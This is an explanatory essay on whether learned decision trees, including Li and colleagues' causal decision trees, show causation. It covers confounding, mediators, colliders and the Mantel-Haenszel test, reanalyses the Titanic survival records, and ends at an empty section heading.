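# Whether explanations that match common knowledge show causation: learned models of income and survival

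## What a learned tree says and what a causal claim says

A decision tree is a model that predicts an outcome from the answers to a sequence of questions about a case. In a tree learned from census records, the questions might be whether a person is under 30 and then whether they have more than twelve years of schooling, leading to a prediction that they earn more or less than $50,000 a year. A tree learned from the Titanic's records might use sex and then cabin class to predict survival. An algorithm chooses the questions based on the data. Decision trees are appealing largely because a layperson can follow them from top to bottom.

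A split in a learned tree can help predict income even if the factor it tests has no effect on income. Readers still tend to interpret splits causally. They take a split on "under 30" at the top of an income tree to mean that youth keeps earnings down, and few object because people already believe that young workers earn less. Whether agreement with common knowledge helps readers distinguish prediction from causation depends on what a split and a causal effect are.

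### How an algorithm grows a tree

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described a program called ID3 whose basic procedure is still the easiest to follow. The worked example has fourteen Saturday mornings. Each has an outlook, a temperature, a humidity and a wind reading, and a label marking it as suitable or unsuitable for some unnamed activity. Nine are suitable and five are not. ID3 starts by measuring how uncertain the label is before any question. For p cases of one kind and n of the other, the measure in bits is

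I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

The entropy, in bits, is 0 when every case has the same label and 1 when the cases divide evenly between two labels. For nine cases with one label and five with the other, it is 0.940.

Splitting the mornings by outlook gives three groups. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. All four overcast mornings are suitable, which leaves none. Three of the five rainy mornings are suitable, which again leaves 0.971 bits. The average uncertainty, weighted by group size, is (5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694 bits. The information gain of outlook is the drop from 0.940 to 0.694, which Quinlan gives as 0.246 bits. Humidity gains 0.151 bits, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 splits on outlook first. It then repeats the calculation within each group. Humidity completely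 separates the labels among the sunny mornings, and wind does so among the rainy ones. The finished tree classifies all fourteen mornings correctly without using temperature.

Nothing in this procedure refers to what would happen if somebody changed an attribute. Gain is also symmetrical, since the outlook carries exactly as much information about the label as the label carries about the outlook. A column for how full the beach car park was by noon might well become the first question if it were added, although filling the car park does not affect the weather. Temperature's absence from the tree does not mean that it is irrelevant, because the other questions were enough to sort the cases. Quinlan notes that ID3, which settles one question at a time, may overlook better trees, and that many different trees usually fit the same cases perfectly. A reader who took splits for causes would get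 a different causal story from each of those trees.

### Causal effects and observed differences

A causal claim compares the same person under two conditions. A patient's potential outcomes are Y¹ with a treatment and Y⁰ without it, and the causal effect of the treatment on that patient is Y¹ − Y⁰. Nobody can observe both outcomes, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one. Statisticians therefore estimate the average effect over a population, which they can do using different people under suitable assumptions. Holland also required that each person could have been in either condition, so in his view schooling can be a cause of a test score, but a student's race or gender cannot. On that view, a tree's split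 on sex has no causal effect to estimate until someone specifies what would be changed.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and Robins, shows that the average effect of a treatment can differ from the observed difference between the treated and the untreated. Its example is an invented family of twenty Greek gods, with both potential outcomes given for each. Ten would die if all of them had a heart transplant, and ten if none did, so the average effect is zero (the transplant harms six, helps six, and makes no difference to eight). But seven of the thirteen who had the transplant died (54%), compared with three of the seven who didn't have one (43%), so the operation would look dangerous to anyone who had only the hospital's records.

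Li, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Decision Trees*, give a case closer to machine learning. They proposed a tree that picks its splits by a causal test instead of information gain, and they motivated it with an ordinary tree that seems to show that using Tinder, the matchmaking app, helps people recover from a disease. Most of the app's users are young, most non-users are old, and the young recover anyway. Suppose, with invented counts, that there are 400 patients:

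| | App users who recovered | Non-users who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 144 of 160 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Old | 16 of 40 (40%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| All | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Users recover more often by 30 percentage points. Within each age group the difference is zero. If age is the only thing that sets users apart from non-users, the users would have recovered at a rate of 80% without the app too, and this is the figure that the bottom row conceals. In general,

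observed difference = effect on the treated + difference the groups would have shown anyway.

In this example, that is 30 = 0 + 30. Randomly assigning the app would bring the last term close to zero in a large trial, because both groups would have about the same share of old people.

Whether an ordinary tree-learning algorithm splits on app use depends on which columns the data includes. If app use is the only predictor, the algorithm splits on it, for a gain of 0.073 bits. If age is also included, the algorithm splits on age first, for a gain of 0.214 bits, and splitting on app use then gains nothing in either age group. The ordinary method therefore correctly leaves app use out, but only because age happens to be the better predictor.

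High accuracy offers no protection either. Li and colleagues constructed eighty records with three yes-or-no attributes, A, B and C, and a tree that classifies all eighty correctly by asking about A and then B. To estimate the effect of A they compared records alike on B and C. Of the four possible groups, three lack overlap: they contain only records with A or only records without it, so there is nothing to compare. In the fourth, every record has the same outcome. The tree predicts perfectly, and the data hold no evidence that A does anything. (Information gain would in fact put B first in these data, at 0.467 bits against 0.311 for A, but the same comparison for B comes to nothing in the same way.)

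### What comparing like with like does

Splitting the patients by age before comparing them is an example of stratification, which means comparing cases only within groups that are alike on chosen variables, then combining the comparisons. This worked for the app because of the role age played, but stratifying on some variables that play other roles distorts the comparison.

A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Parents of newborns buy night lights and also sleep badly, so households with night lights are more tired than households without. Among households with a newborn, the link disappears unless something else ties the two together. Confounding can also make a real effect appear reversed. In a hypothetical case from *Causal Inference*, aspirin halves five-year mortality, yet patients who take it die at one and a half times the rate of those who do not, because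 doctors prescribe it to people at high risk of cardiovascular death. In *On the definition of a confounder* (2013), VanderWeele and Shpitser prefer a stricter definition, in which a confounder is a variable determined before the supposed cause that belongs to some minimal set sufficient to remove the bias. The stricter definition matters in practice because comparing people of the same age may leave a bias that only age and health together would remove.

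A *mediator* is a factor through which a cause produces part of its effect. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) gives the example of teacher training, which improves how teachers interact with pupils and thereby helps the pupils' cognitive development. If an analyst compares only classrooms with equally good interaction, this benefit disappears from the results even though the training worked. Sometimes an analyst may want to exclude the effect that passes through a mediator. Hardt and Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), treat the choice of department as a plausible mediator between gender and admission to the University of California, Berkeley. Comparing applicants within departments then leaves out any influence gender has through that choice, so it answers a narrower question.

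A *collider* is a factor that two others influence, and comparing only people with the same value of it creates an association between those two that was not there before. The standard example, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also uses, is a hospital. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 100 people in a town of 1,000, 10 people have both, and the hospital admits everyone with either disease and nobody else. In the town, the chance of having the second disease is 10% whether or not someone has the first. Among the 190 patients, 10% of those with the first disease have the second, but everyone without the first has the second, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. Looking only at patients therefore creates a strong negative association between the diseases. Real admissions don't follow such a strict rule, and *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable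 Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) points out that the size of the bias depends on how strongly the collider is associated with each of its two causes.

The last of these roles, the *proxy*, is common in census files and passenger lists. A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one, as reading glasses might stand in for age. Comparing cases with the same proxy value usually removes only some of the confounding. Suppose the patients' file has no age column but does record reading glasses, which 70% of the old and 30% of the young wear. Comparing wearers with wearers and non-wearers with non-wearers cuts the app's apparent benefit from 30 points to about 27, although the true benefit is zero. Given glasses and app use, the tree-growing algorithm would again put the app at the top. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a proxy removes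 all the confounding only if it captures everything that flows from the hidden confounder to the treatment, or everything that flows from it to the outcome, and reading glasses do neither.

A table of counts does not show which of these roles a variable has. Suppose the rows for the same 400 patients separated people who go out regularly from people who stay at home, instead of young from old, and every number stayed the same. If using the app causes people to go out, going out is a mediator, and (with no confounder) the 30 points are a real effect that the row-by-row comparison hides. The same figures are consistent with an effect of zero or 30 points, and choosing between them requires knowledge about age, apps and going out that is not in the table.

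### Three meanings of "right"

Asking whether an explanation is right can mean asking whether it convinces people, whether it describes the model, or whether it is true of the world. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because asking people whether an explanation appeals to them measures its plausibility.

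Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, make the same distinction in a review of research on explaining models. They call agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs Coherence, and faithfulness to the model Correctness. Of the 312 papers they found that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, a third offered only anecdotal evidence for it, in practice a few examples that look reasonable. The review reasonably leaves causality outside its scope, but a method could therefore do well on both properties without anyone having asked whether its explanations were true of anything except the model.

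A small decision tree that makes the predictions itself is a faithful explanation by construction, because the explanation and the model are the same thing. Even a split that looks odd is one the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking claims of faithfulness on trust, and their warning applies if the tree is a simplified copy of a larger model. In that case, someone has to measure how often the two agree.

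The tree, however, is faithful to a way of sorting cases. If the "used Tinder" column in the patient file, which lacks age, were renamed "took a daily vitamin", the tree would still split on that column, still predict better recovery for one group than the other (80% against 50%), and be exactly as faithful as before. The effect within each age group would still be zero. But the tree would seem more plausible, and many readers who would have laughed at the first version would accept the second.

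## The causal decision tree and its test by common sense

Li and colleagues built stratification into how the tree is grown. Their causal decision tree has the same shape as an ordinary one, but it can split on a column only if that column is linked to the outcome among cases that are alike on the other relevant columns. In the Tinder example, when age is recorded, app use scores almost zero and youth scores 75, where any score above 3.84 counts as a link. The tree therefore splits on age and leaves out app use.

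In Li and colleagues' tree for the Titanic, the split on "female" means that sex is causally related to survival, not just that it helps predict who drowned. A split lower down has the same meaning, but only for the cases that reach it. They call this a context-specific causal relationship.

### How the algorithm grows the tree

The algorithm needs yes-or-no data, a significance level (0.05 in all the experiments) and a maximum height. At each node it takes the cases that have reached that node and goes through four steps:

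1. Find the columns correlated with the outcome among these cases, keeping at most the ten strongest.
2. For each of these columns in turn, sort the cases into strata that agree on all the others, and compute the Mantel-Haenszel statistic for the column and the outcome.
3. Split on the column with the largest statistic, if that statistic is significant. If it isn't, stop and predict the commoner outcome.
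4. Set the chosen column aside and repeat the procedure within each branch.

The limit of ten exists because the number of strata grows quickly. Nine yes-or-no columns can already define 512 strata, and many will contain nobody to compare. Li and colleagues give hobbies and favourite films as examples of columns that would only spread the cases in a medical study across more strata.

A pruning step then merges any two sibling leaves that predict the same outcome, regardless of the effect of the factor that separates them. For example, if a factor raises the chance of a high income from 10% to 30%, "no" is still the more common outcome on both sides, so both leaves predict "no". Pruning then removes the split unless another split below it survives.

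### The Mantel-Haenszel statistic

Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, designed the test for studies that start with people who have a disease and look back for factors that are commoner among them than among people without it. Their illustration was lung cancer in women. For each stratum, let a be the number of cases with both the factor and the outcome, b the number with the factor only, c the number with the outcome only, d the number with neither, and n the total. Summing over the strata,

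MH = ( |Σ (ad − bc)/n| − ½ )² ÷ Σ [ (a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d) / (n²(n − 1)) ].

*Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives each term in the first sum as the difference in outcome rates between cases with and without the factor, multiplied by a weight of (a+b)(c+d)/n. Strata that contain only one of the two groups have zero weight and drop out. The second sum is the variance that the first would have if factor and outcome were unrelated in every stratum, and the ½ is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If there is no link in any stratum, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 in about one in twenty large samples.

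Li and colleagues illustrate the method with 100 invented records that have three attributes, A, B and C, and an outcome Y. To test A, they stratify on B and C:

| Stratum | Y = 1 among cases with A | Y = 1 among cases without A | Term in first sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0, C = 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0, C = 1 | 0 of 5 | 20 of 20 | −4 | 0.667 |
| B = 1, C = 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +5 | 1.316 |
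| B = 1, C = 1 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 20 | +8.571 | 2.161 |
| Total | | | 9.571 | 4.143 |

The statistic is therefore (9.571 − 0.5)² / 4.143 = 19.9. The 2015 version of the paper prints 17.5, which doesn't follow from its own formula. Li and colleagues then test B among the sixty records without A. The two strata of C contribute −5 and −10, with variances of 1.316 and 2.564, so the statistic is (15 − 0.5)² / 3.880 = 54.2, but the paper prints 49. Neither error changes the test results, since all four figures are far above the threshold of 3.84.

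Another slip puts the wrong variable at the root of the tree. The paper chooses A without ever computing the statistic for B on all 100 records. B's value is 25.0 and A's is 19.9, so by the algorithm's own rule B belongs at the root. (An ordinary chi-squared test would exclude C from the stratification, with a value of 2.9, but B's statistic would still be higher than A's, at 26.6 to 21.6.) A reader could not have caught the mistake by common sense, because A, B and C are only letters.

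### What a large value means

In the second row of the table, every case with A has Y = 0 and every case without A has Y = 1, the reverse of the third and fourth rows. The formula pools this stratum with the other three and gives a weighted average difference of 42 percentage points, which matches none of the individual differences of 0, −100, +100 and +100.

Li and colleagues write that the test checks whether an association is consistent across strata, and they treat such consistency as a strong sign of a direct cause. But the test's null hypothesis is that there is no association in any stratum, and rejecting it doesn't show that the association is consistent. The Breslow-Day test checks whether the strata have equal odds ratios. SAS's manual *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Statistics* lists it alongside a warning that the Mantel-Haenszel test has little power when the association in some strata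 is in the opposite direction from the others. Suppose the contrary stratum in the example held 27 cases with A and 27 without, instead of 5 and 20. The first sum would fall from 9.571 to 0.071 and the statistic to almost zero, although A would still separate the outcomes perfectly in three of the four strata. Qiu and colleagues add that the test can produce too many false positives if an analyst uses it to ask whether the *average* effect is zero, because its variance is generally correct only when no stratum has an effect.

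The factor with the largest statistic also does not necessarily have the largest effect. In a single stratum of 1,000 cases, a factor present in half of them and associated with a rise in the outcome from 40% to 60% has a statistic of 39. A factor present in only 20 cases and associated with a rise from 50% to 90% has a statistic of 11. The algorithm would split on the first factor, although the second is associated with a rise twice as large. Whether a factor appears at the top of a causal decision tree therefore depends partly on how evenly it divides the cases.

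### Causal sufficiency and what it leaves open

Concluding that variables linked within strata are causally related requires causal sufficiency, the assumption that every common cause of the variables studied has been measured. Li and colleagues state openly that the attributes used for stratification have to capture the differences between individuals. If they don't, the algorithm cannot detect this. Suppose again that the patients' file has reading glasses in place of age. Tinder use then scores about 30 after stratification on glasses, while glasses score about 8 after stratification on Tinder use. The causal decision tree therefore puts Tinder use at the root, as the ordinary tree did, and labels it a cause.

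Sufficiency isn't enough on its own, because the algorithm uses correlation to pick its strata. Li and colleagues want to stratify on attributes that may affect the outcome, but correlation also lets in mediators and effects of the outcome. Suppose that, in the town with two unrelated diseases and one hospital, the first disease is the outcome and the columns are the second disease and admission to hospital. There are no common causes, so none is missing. Across the town, only admission correlates with the first disease, so it becomes the root, with a statistic of 467. Among the 190 patients, the second disease then has a statistic of 150. Anyone who reads the tree as Li and colleagues intend would wrongly conclude that being in hospital causes the first disease and that the second disease protects admitted patients against it.

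Li and colleagues argue that stratifying on some attributes is better than stratifying on none. That is true for the reading glasses, because stratifying on them removes a little of the false benefit, but it is not true for the hospital.

### Judging the trees by common sense

For most real data nobody knows the true causes, so the authors needed another way to check their trees. They rejected predictive accuracy as a test, with good reason, given their own perfectly accurate tree for the eighty records. Instead they used what they call "a common sense approach". They chose "two data sets from which the results could make sense to ordinary people", the Titanic's records and an extract from the 1994 US census, grew a causal decision tree and an ordinary one from each, and checked whether the results were reasonable.

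This test was very informal. The authors judged the splits themselves and recruited no ordinary people to do so. They did not write down beforehand which splits they expected or what would count as a failure, and every split they discussed from their own trees passed. They also concede that the top levels of the ordinary trees were "quite interpretable" on the same data, which they attribute to the causal relationships being evident there. If so, a method designed to find causes and a method designed only to predict both passed, and the test could not show which was better at finding causes.

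The causal decision tree algorithm was meant to be fast and to find causal signals "automatically without user interactions", so no user specifies that admission comes after illness, or that one column is a mediator and another a confounder. Such knowledge could have improved the choice of strata. People's beliefs about the world were used only after the tree was finished, to judge whether it looked right.

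Other researchers have also judged their results by plausibility. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on finding causal relationships in data, published at machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. Of the studies that used real-world data, 36% included qualitative assessments, in which experts discuss whether the relationships found are plausible. Only 7.5% tested whether the model could predict the result of an intervention it had not seen, which the reviewers consider the test closest to what practitioners want. Among studies whose data included interventions, 89% did not run this test. Neither the census nor the passenger list that Li and colleagues used included interventions.

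### Tests on invented data

As well as judging their trees by common sense, the authors tested them on data generated from random causal networks, where they knew the right answer. They made 50 data sets of 10,000 cases, drawing a random network for each and picking a variable with three to seven direct neighbours as the outcome. They compared their trees with the PC algorithm, a standard method for recovering causal networks. As *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* explains, PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if it finds the two variables independent, either on their own or with some of the other variables held fixed. PC also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

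The measure was recall, the share of the true relationships that a method finds. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, which used 50 more data sets.

| Variables | Causal decision tree | PC | Causal decision tree, within contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 75% | 81% |
| 40 | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| 60 | 89% | 78% | 85% |
| 80 | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| 100 | 85% | 94% | 78% |

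In the first experiment, the tree did better than PC in three of the five groups, and the averages were close, at 86% and 83%. But the list of true relationships included every variable directly connected to the outcome, whether cause or effect. If the outcome had been income, a tree that named owning a holiday home as a causal factor would have been counted as correct. The experiment therefore did not test the direction of causation. The Mantel-Haenszel statistic could not have shown the direction, because swapping the factor and the outcome within a stratum leaves its value unchanged. Counts alone often cannot show it either. *MRPC*, a paper on software for inferring causal graphs, gives an example in which a causal chain of three variables fits the data equally well in either direction.

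Recall also does not penalize false findings, so a tree that named every column would score 100%. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, shows that even random guesses can score high. Petersen drew 1,000 random networks with seven links each and compared them with a true network of five variables and eight links. The typical random network recovered 75% of the true links, and 86% of its own links were correct. Under random guessing, expected recall is the number of links guessed divided by the number possible. Petersen also objects to the usual practice of comparing a new algorithm only with existing ones, because this cannot show that any of them works.

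The same arithmetic gives a rough baseline for the trees. With the height limit of five, as the algorithm counts it, a tree can have at most 15 splits. A data set of 20 variables has 19 candidates, so a full tree of 15 different columns chosen at random would include 79% of the true neighbours on average. The trees' 85% is not much better. With 100 variables, the same random tree would include only 15%, so 85% is clear evidence that the method detects real connections. Li and colleagues do not report how many columns their trees used, so the results for the smaller data sets are hard to interpret.

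The second experiment has a worse problem. Each of its networks had a single link, between the outcome and one other variable, and the remaining variables were isolated. All 50 trees correctly put the linked variable at the root. To score the splits below the root, the authors divided the data by that variable, ran PC-select (a simplified PC that looks only for variables related to a chosen outcome) on each half, and treated its findings as the truth. But if the data followed the network, no other variable was related to the outcome in either half. PC-select's findings would then be accidents of sampling, and the 77% to 89% would measure how often two tests of association produced the same chance findings. Every tree had splits below the root. The authors had switched off pruning for this experiment because it cut too much from data sets in which one outcome was much more common than the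 other.

Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real data. Brouillard and colleagues point out that synthetic data usually satisfy causal sufficiency by design, whereas real problems seldom do. When *CausalArena* (2026) compared methods on real tables with published causal graphs, the ranking from synthetic data did not hold. Stricter tests now exist for physical systems. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) provides measurements from real apparatus with a known causal graph, and scores methods by how many of the true directed links they find and how many of the links they report are true. No such graph exists for census income or for survival on the Titanic.

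### What the authors claim for the trees

Li and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their examples. They write that they "tolerate certain false positives" and expect a dedicated observational study to follow up what the algorithm finds. They say a causal decision tree may not confirm a causal relationship, but it removes many spurious ones and leaves practitioners with a smaller set of good hypotheses. This is a reasonable use for a fast screening method, and it fits the test's origins. Mantel and Haenszel held that a single retrospective study yields "only leads", and that its findings are about association, not cause and effect. They also advised stricter thresholds for comparisons chosen after looking at the data. Every split below the root of a tree is chosen this way, yet Li and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.05 throughout the tree in their experiments.

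Elsewhere Li and colleagues make stronger claims. After computing the statistic for A, they conclude that A and Y "have a causal relationship", and in the abstract of the 2017 journal version they write that the trees "can identify meaningful causal relationships". If the splits are hypotheses, each still needs the follow-up study. The Titanic and census trees had none in the 2015 paper, where Li and colleagues went straight from the finished trees to explaining why the splits made sense.

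## Sex and cabin class in the Titanic tree

The Titanic tree has two splits. The first is on "female", and the tree predicts death for everyone who was not female. The second divides women and girls on "third class", predicting death for those in third class and survival for the others. Li and colleagues call the first split sensible because women had priority for the limited number of lifeboats, and the second reasonable because passengers in the lowest class of cabin had less chance to escape. Historical evidence supports the first explanation well. The second split compares only women and girls with each other, which few readers would guess from the explanation.

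### The records

The data cover 2,201 people and come from the British Board of Trade's 1912 report on the sinking. Dawson (1995) published them in *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited* for teachers, who had been sharing a different version that left out the crew. Each record gives a person's class (first, second, third or crew), sex and age (adult or child), and whether they survived.

| | Women and girls who survived | Men and boys who survived | All who survived |
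|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 141 of 145 (97.2%) | 62 of 180 (34.4%) | 203 of 325 (62.5%) |
| Second class | 93 of 106 (87.7%) | 25 of 179 (14.0%) | 118 of 285 (41.4%) |
| Third class | 90 of 196 (45.9%) | 88 of 510 (17.3%) | 178 of 706 (25.2%) |
| Crew | 20 of 23 (87.0%) | 192 of 862 (22.3%) | 212 of 885 (24.0%) |
| All | 344 of 470 (73.2%) | 367 of 1,731 (21.2%) | 711 of 2,201 (32.3%) |

Li and colleagues turned class into four yes-or-no columns and kept sex as a fifth. They left out age without giving a reason, which is odd because the rule they appeal to is usually called "women and children first". In the official figures, all 30 children in first and second class survived, but only 27 of the 79 in third class did.

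Teachers use these records as a puzzle, without naming the event. Simonoff (1997), in *The "Unusual Episode" and a Second Statistics Course*, gave students the survival rates by sex, age and "economic status", together with a full statistical analysis, and asked what had happened. Of the 30 who answered, 3 were right, 11 guessed a disease, 6 a military engagement and 4 gunshots. When somebody in class suggested the Titanic, the whole room started nodding. Until they heard the ship's name, students had thought the same numbers could describe an epidemic or a battle, whereas readers of the tree know the name from the start.

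### Why the crew seem to have done worst

The crew had the lowest survival rate on board, slightly below third class (right-hand column of the table). Yet crew members survived more often than third-class passengers of the same sex (22.3% against 17.3% for men, and 87.0% against 45.9% for women). This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when the groups are subdivided.

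It arises here because women survived far more often than men and made up 28% of third class but less than 3% of the crew. Simonoff gives the same explanation. If the crew had included as large a share of women as third class did, and each sex had kept its own survival rate, about 40% of the crew would have survived. (That figure leans heavily on 23 women.)

The crew had the lowest overall survival rate, but their deficit disappears when men are compared with men and women with women. Comparing within each sex is right here because a person's sex comes before their job or ticket, so it cannot be a mediator. Someone who saw only the totals could easily have explained the deficit by saying that sailors stay at their posts while passengers leave, which matches what most people believe about duty at sea.

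### How much of the first-class advantage remains

The survival rate of first-class passengers was 35.4 percentage points higher than that of everyone else on board (62.5% against 27.1%). But 45% of first-class passengers were women or girls, compared with 17% of the others. Standardisation removes this imbalance by taking the difference in survival within each stratum, then averaging these differences, weighted by each stratum's share of a chosen population.

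| | First class | Everyone else | Difference in points | Number on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 57 of 175 (32.6%) | 281 of 1,492 (18.8%) | 13.7 | 1,667 |
| Women | 140 of 144 (97.2%) | 176 of 281 (62.6%) | 34.6 | 425 |
| Boys | 5 of 5 (100%) | 24 of 59 (40.7%) | 59.3 | 64 |
| Girls | 1 of 1 (100%) | 27 of 44 (61.4%) | 38.6 | 45 |

With everyone on board as the chosen population, the standardised difference is

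(1,667 × 13.7 + 425 × 34.6 + 64 × 59.3 + 45 × 38.6) / 2,201 = 19.6 points.

Nearly half of the original gap therefore came from who travelled in first class. If the chosen population is the first-class passengers, the result is 23.8 points, because a larger share of them were women and the gap among women was wider. Both results are correct, but they apply to different populations.

The rows for children are unreliable because they depend on six children in first class. Dawson later added that one of the six died, contrary to the official figures. If that child was the only first-class girl in the table, the 19.6 points would become 17.6. Standardising by sex and age also does not make the remaining difference a causal effect of the cabin, because the records contain nothing about wealth, language or health and divide age only into adult and child.

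### What the algorithm could compare

Li and colleagues don't report the statistics behind their Titanic tree. The ones below are hand calculations from Dawson's counts, using the algorithm's published steps and an ordinary chi-squared test for correlation. They reproduce the published tree after pruning, but they still need checking against a run of the original program.

At the root, all five columns correlate with survival, so the algorithm tests each one among people who agree on the other four. This test fails for all four class columns, because the other three always determine the fourth. For example, anyone with a "no" for first class, second class and crew must be in third class, and anyone with a "yes" for one of those cannot be. No stratum contains both third-class passengers and other people, so the Mantel-Haenszel formula divides by zero. Only "female" can be tested, because every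 class included both sexes, and its statistic is about 360.

Sex was therefore the only possible root. It would probably have been the root even if the algorithm could have tested every column, because its chi-squared value without stratification is 457, and the next highest, for first class, is 159. The lack of overlap matters more for the paper's claim about third class. Li and colleagues write that third class is "not a causal factor in the whole data set" but becomes one among women, and they use this as an example of a relationship that other causal methods would miss. On these counts, their algorithm could not test third class in the whole data set, so they treated a missing comparison as a finding of no effect.

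Among the 470 women and girls the same problem should arise again, since the four class columns still exclude one another. It doesn't, because of an accident of sample size. Crew women survived at 87.0% and the other women at 72.5%, but with only 23 women in the crew, this difference is not significant (2.3, against a threshold of 3.84). The algorithm therefore drops the crew column. Once it has gone, people with a "no" for both first and second class can be either third-class passengers or crew, and the algorithm has something to compare:

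| Column tested among women and girls | Comparison that remains | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| First class | 145 in first class, 23 in the crew | 3.0 |
| Second class | 106 in second class, 23 in the crew | 0.06 |
| Third class | 196 in third class, 23 in the crew | 12.2 |

Only the third-class column passes the test, so the tree splits on it. That test does not use data on the 251 women and girls in first and second class. If the crew column had passed the correlation test, the algorithm could not have tested any class column, and the tree would have stopped after splitting on sex.

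The split depends on 23 crew women, so a few more deaths among them could have changed it. Three of them died. Second Officer Charles Lightoller, who loaded boats on the port side, testified that he had turned several stewardesses away, according to Titanic Officers' *Second Officer C.H.Lightoller*. If two more crew women had died, the third-class statistic would have fallen to 7.3 and the first-class statistic would have risen to 10.5. The algorithm would then have split on first class, even though nothing had changed for any passenger.

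Li and colleagues attribute this split to cabins. Women who worked on the ship did sleep in different places from third-class passengers, but they presumably also knew the way to the boats and heard early how serious the damage was. Readers who find the explanation reasonable are probably thinking of women in first and second class, who did survive far more often (93%). That belief is accurate, but the statistic that placed the split is not evidence for it.

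The men's side of the tree is also misleading. The algorithm would split the men on first class, with a statistic of 11.3, and then prune the split, because most men died both in first class and outside it. The finished tree therefore doesn't show that 34% of first-class men survived, compared with 20% of other men. Restoring the age column wouldn't change the tree. "Child" would become the strongest column among males, but more than half of the boys died, so pruning would remove that split too. No class column could be tested below that split, because there were no boys in the crew for comparison. The tree would still predict death for the sixteen boys in first and second class, all of whom survived.

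### Why third-class passengers died

*Social Class and Survival on the S.S. Titanic* (Hall, 1986) describes how the official inquiry, led by Lord Mersey, dealt with three explanations for the deaths in third class. The inquiry rejected deliberate exclusion from the boats, relying largely on a lawyer's assurance that there was no evidence of it, although no third-class passenger had testified. It also rejected the layout of the ship, despite hearing that a maze of ladders and passageways lay between third class and the boats. Lightoller had needed two weeks to find his way around with confidence. The inquiry preferred to believe that emigrants were slow to abandon their belongings and that many did not understand English.

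The point about language must have seemed like common sense in 1912, and Hall tested it. Among women and children in third class, 22 of 52 British passengers survived (42%), 32 of 64 Irish (50%), and 48 of 116 from elsewhere (41%). Chance alone could produce differences this large. Speaking English appears to have had little effect on survival, at least for the groups as a whole.

The explanation that Li and colleagues found reasonable is close to one the inquiry had dismissed. Hall thinks the inquiry was wrong to dismiss it, and lists the position of the boats among the likely causes. The others are that the crew looked after first- and second-class passengers first, left third-class passengers to find their own way, and kept some of them off the boat deck. Hall offers these causes as a starting point for research in the primary sources.

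The position of the cabins cannot fully explain who survived. Among adult men, 16.2% of those in third class survived, but only 8.3% of those in second class, who had fewer passageways to get through. Lawrence Beesley, a second-class survivor quoted by Hall, suggested that third-class passengers could come up to the second-class deck, but nobody expected second-class women to board from the first-class deck, so second-class men were at the back of a longer queue. The column "third class" is a proxy for all of these factors. Better signs, unlocked gates and a different order of boarding would each have helped different people, and the split does not show which would have saved the most lives.

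### Testimony about the lifeboats

The case for treating sex as a cause of survival is much stronger, and little of it comes from the tree. An officer beside a lifeboat could have ignored the sex of the person in front of him, which here answers Holland's objection that nobody can assign a person's sex. The causal question is how many men and women would have lived if the officers had filled the boats without regard to sex.

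Witnesses described officers using sex to decide who could board the lifeboats. Hall reports that the crew on the port side refused all male passengers, while the crew on the starboard side let men in when they could find no more women, which saved several men from first class. Titanic Officers records that Lightoller, when asked how he had chosen people, answered "by their sex". This testimony differs from the survival counts because it describes how people were chosen, and it would be informative even if nobody had counted the survivors.

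The testimony is not fully reliable. Dawson notes that witnesses tended to overstate the number of women and children in the boats and understate the number of crew, so some of them remembered events in the way people wanted to hear. They also disagreed about how willingly the men gave way. Lightoller told American senators that the men "could not have stood quieter if they had been in church", according to the transcript in Titanic Inquiry's *United States Senate Inquiry*, but Hall describes two attempts by men to rush the boats late in the evacuation, both stopped by armed crew. The accounts agree, however, that the officers applied a rule, and a rule enforced with guns would have affected survival in much the same way as one that everybody accepted.

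The counts fit this account. Females survived more often than males in every class, by 63 percentage points in first class, 74 in second, 29 in third and 65 in the crew. Confounding is also less of a concern for sex than for cabin class, which depended partly on money, because nothing about the voyage determined a passenger's sex. The men and women aboard may still have differed in other ways, such as age or whether they were travelling alone, but it is hard to see how such differences could produce gaps this large.

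### Other shipwrecks

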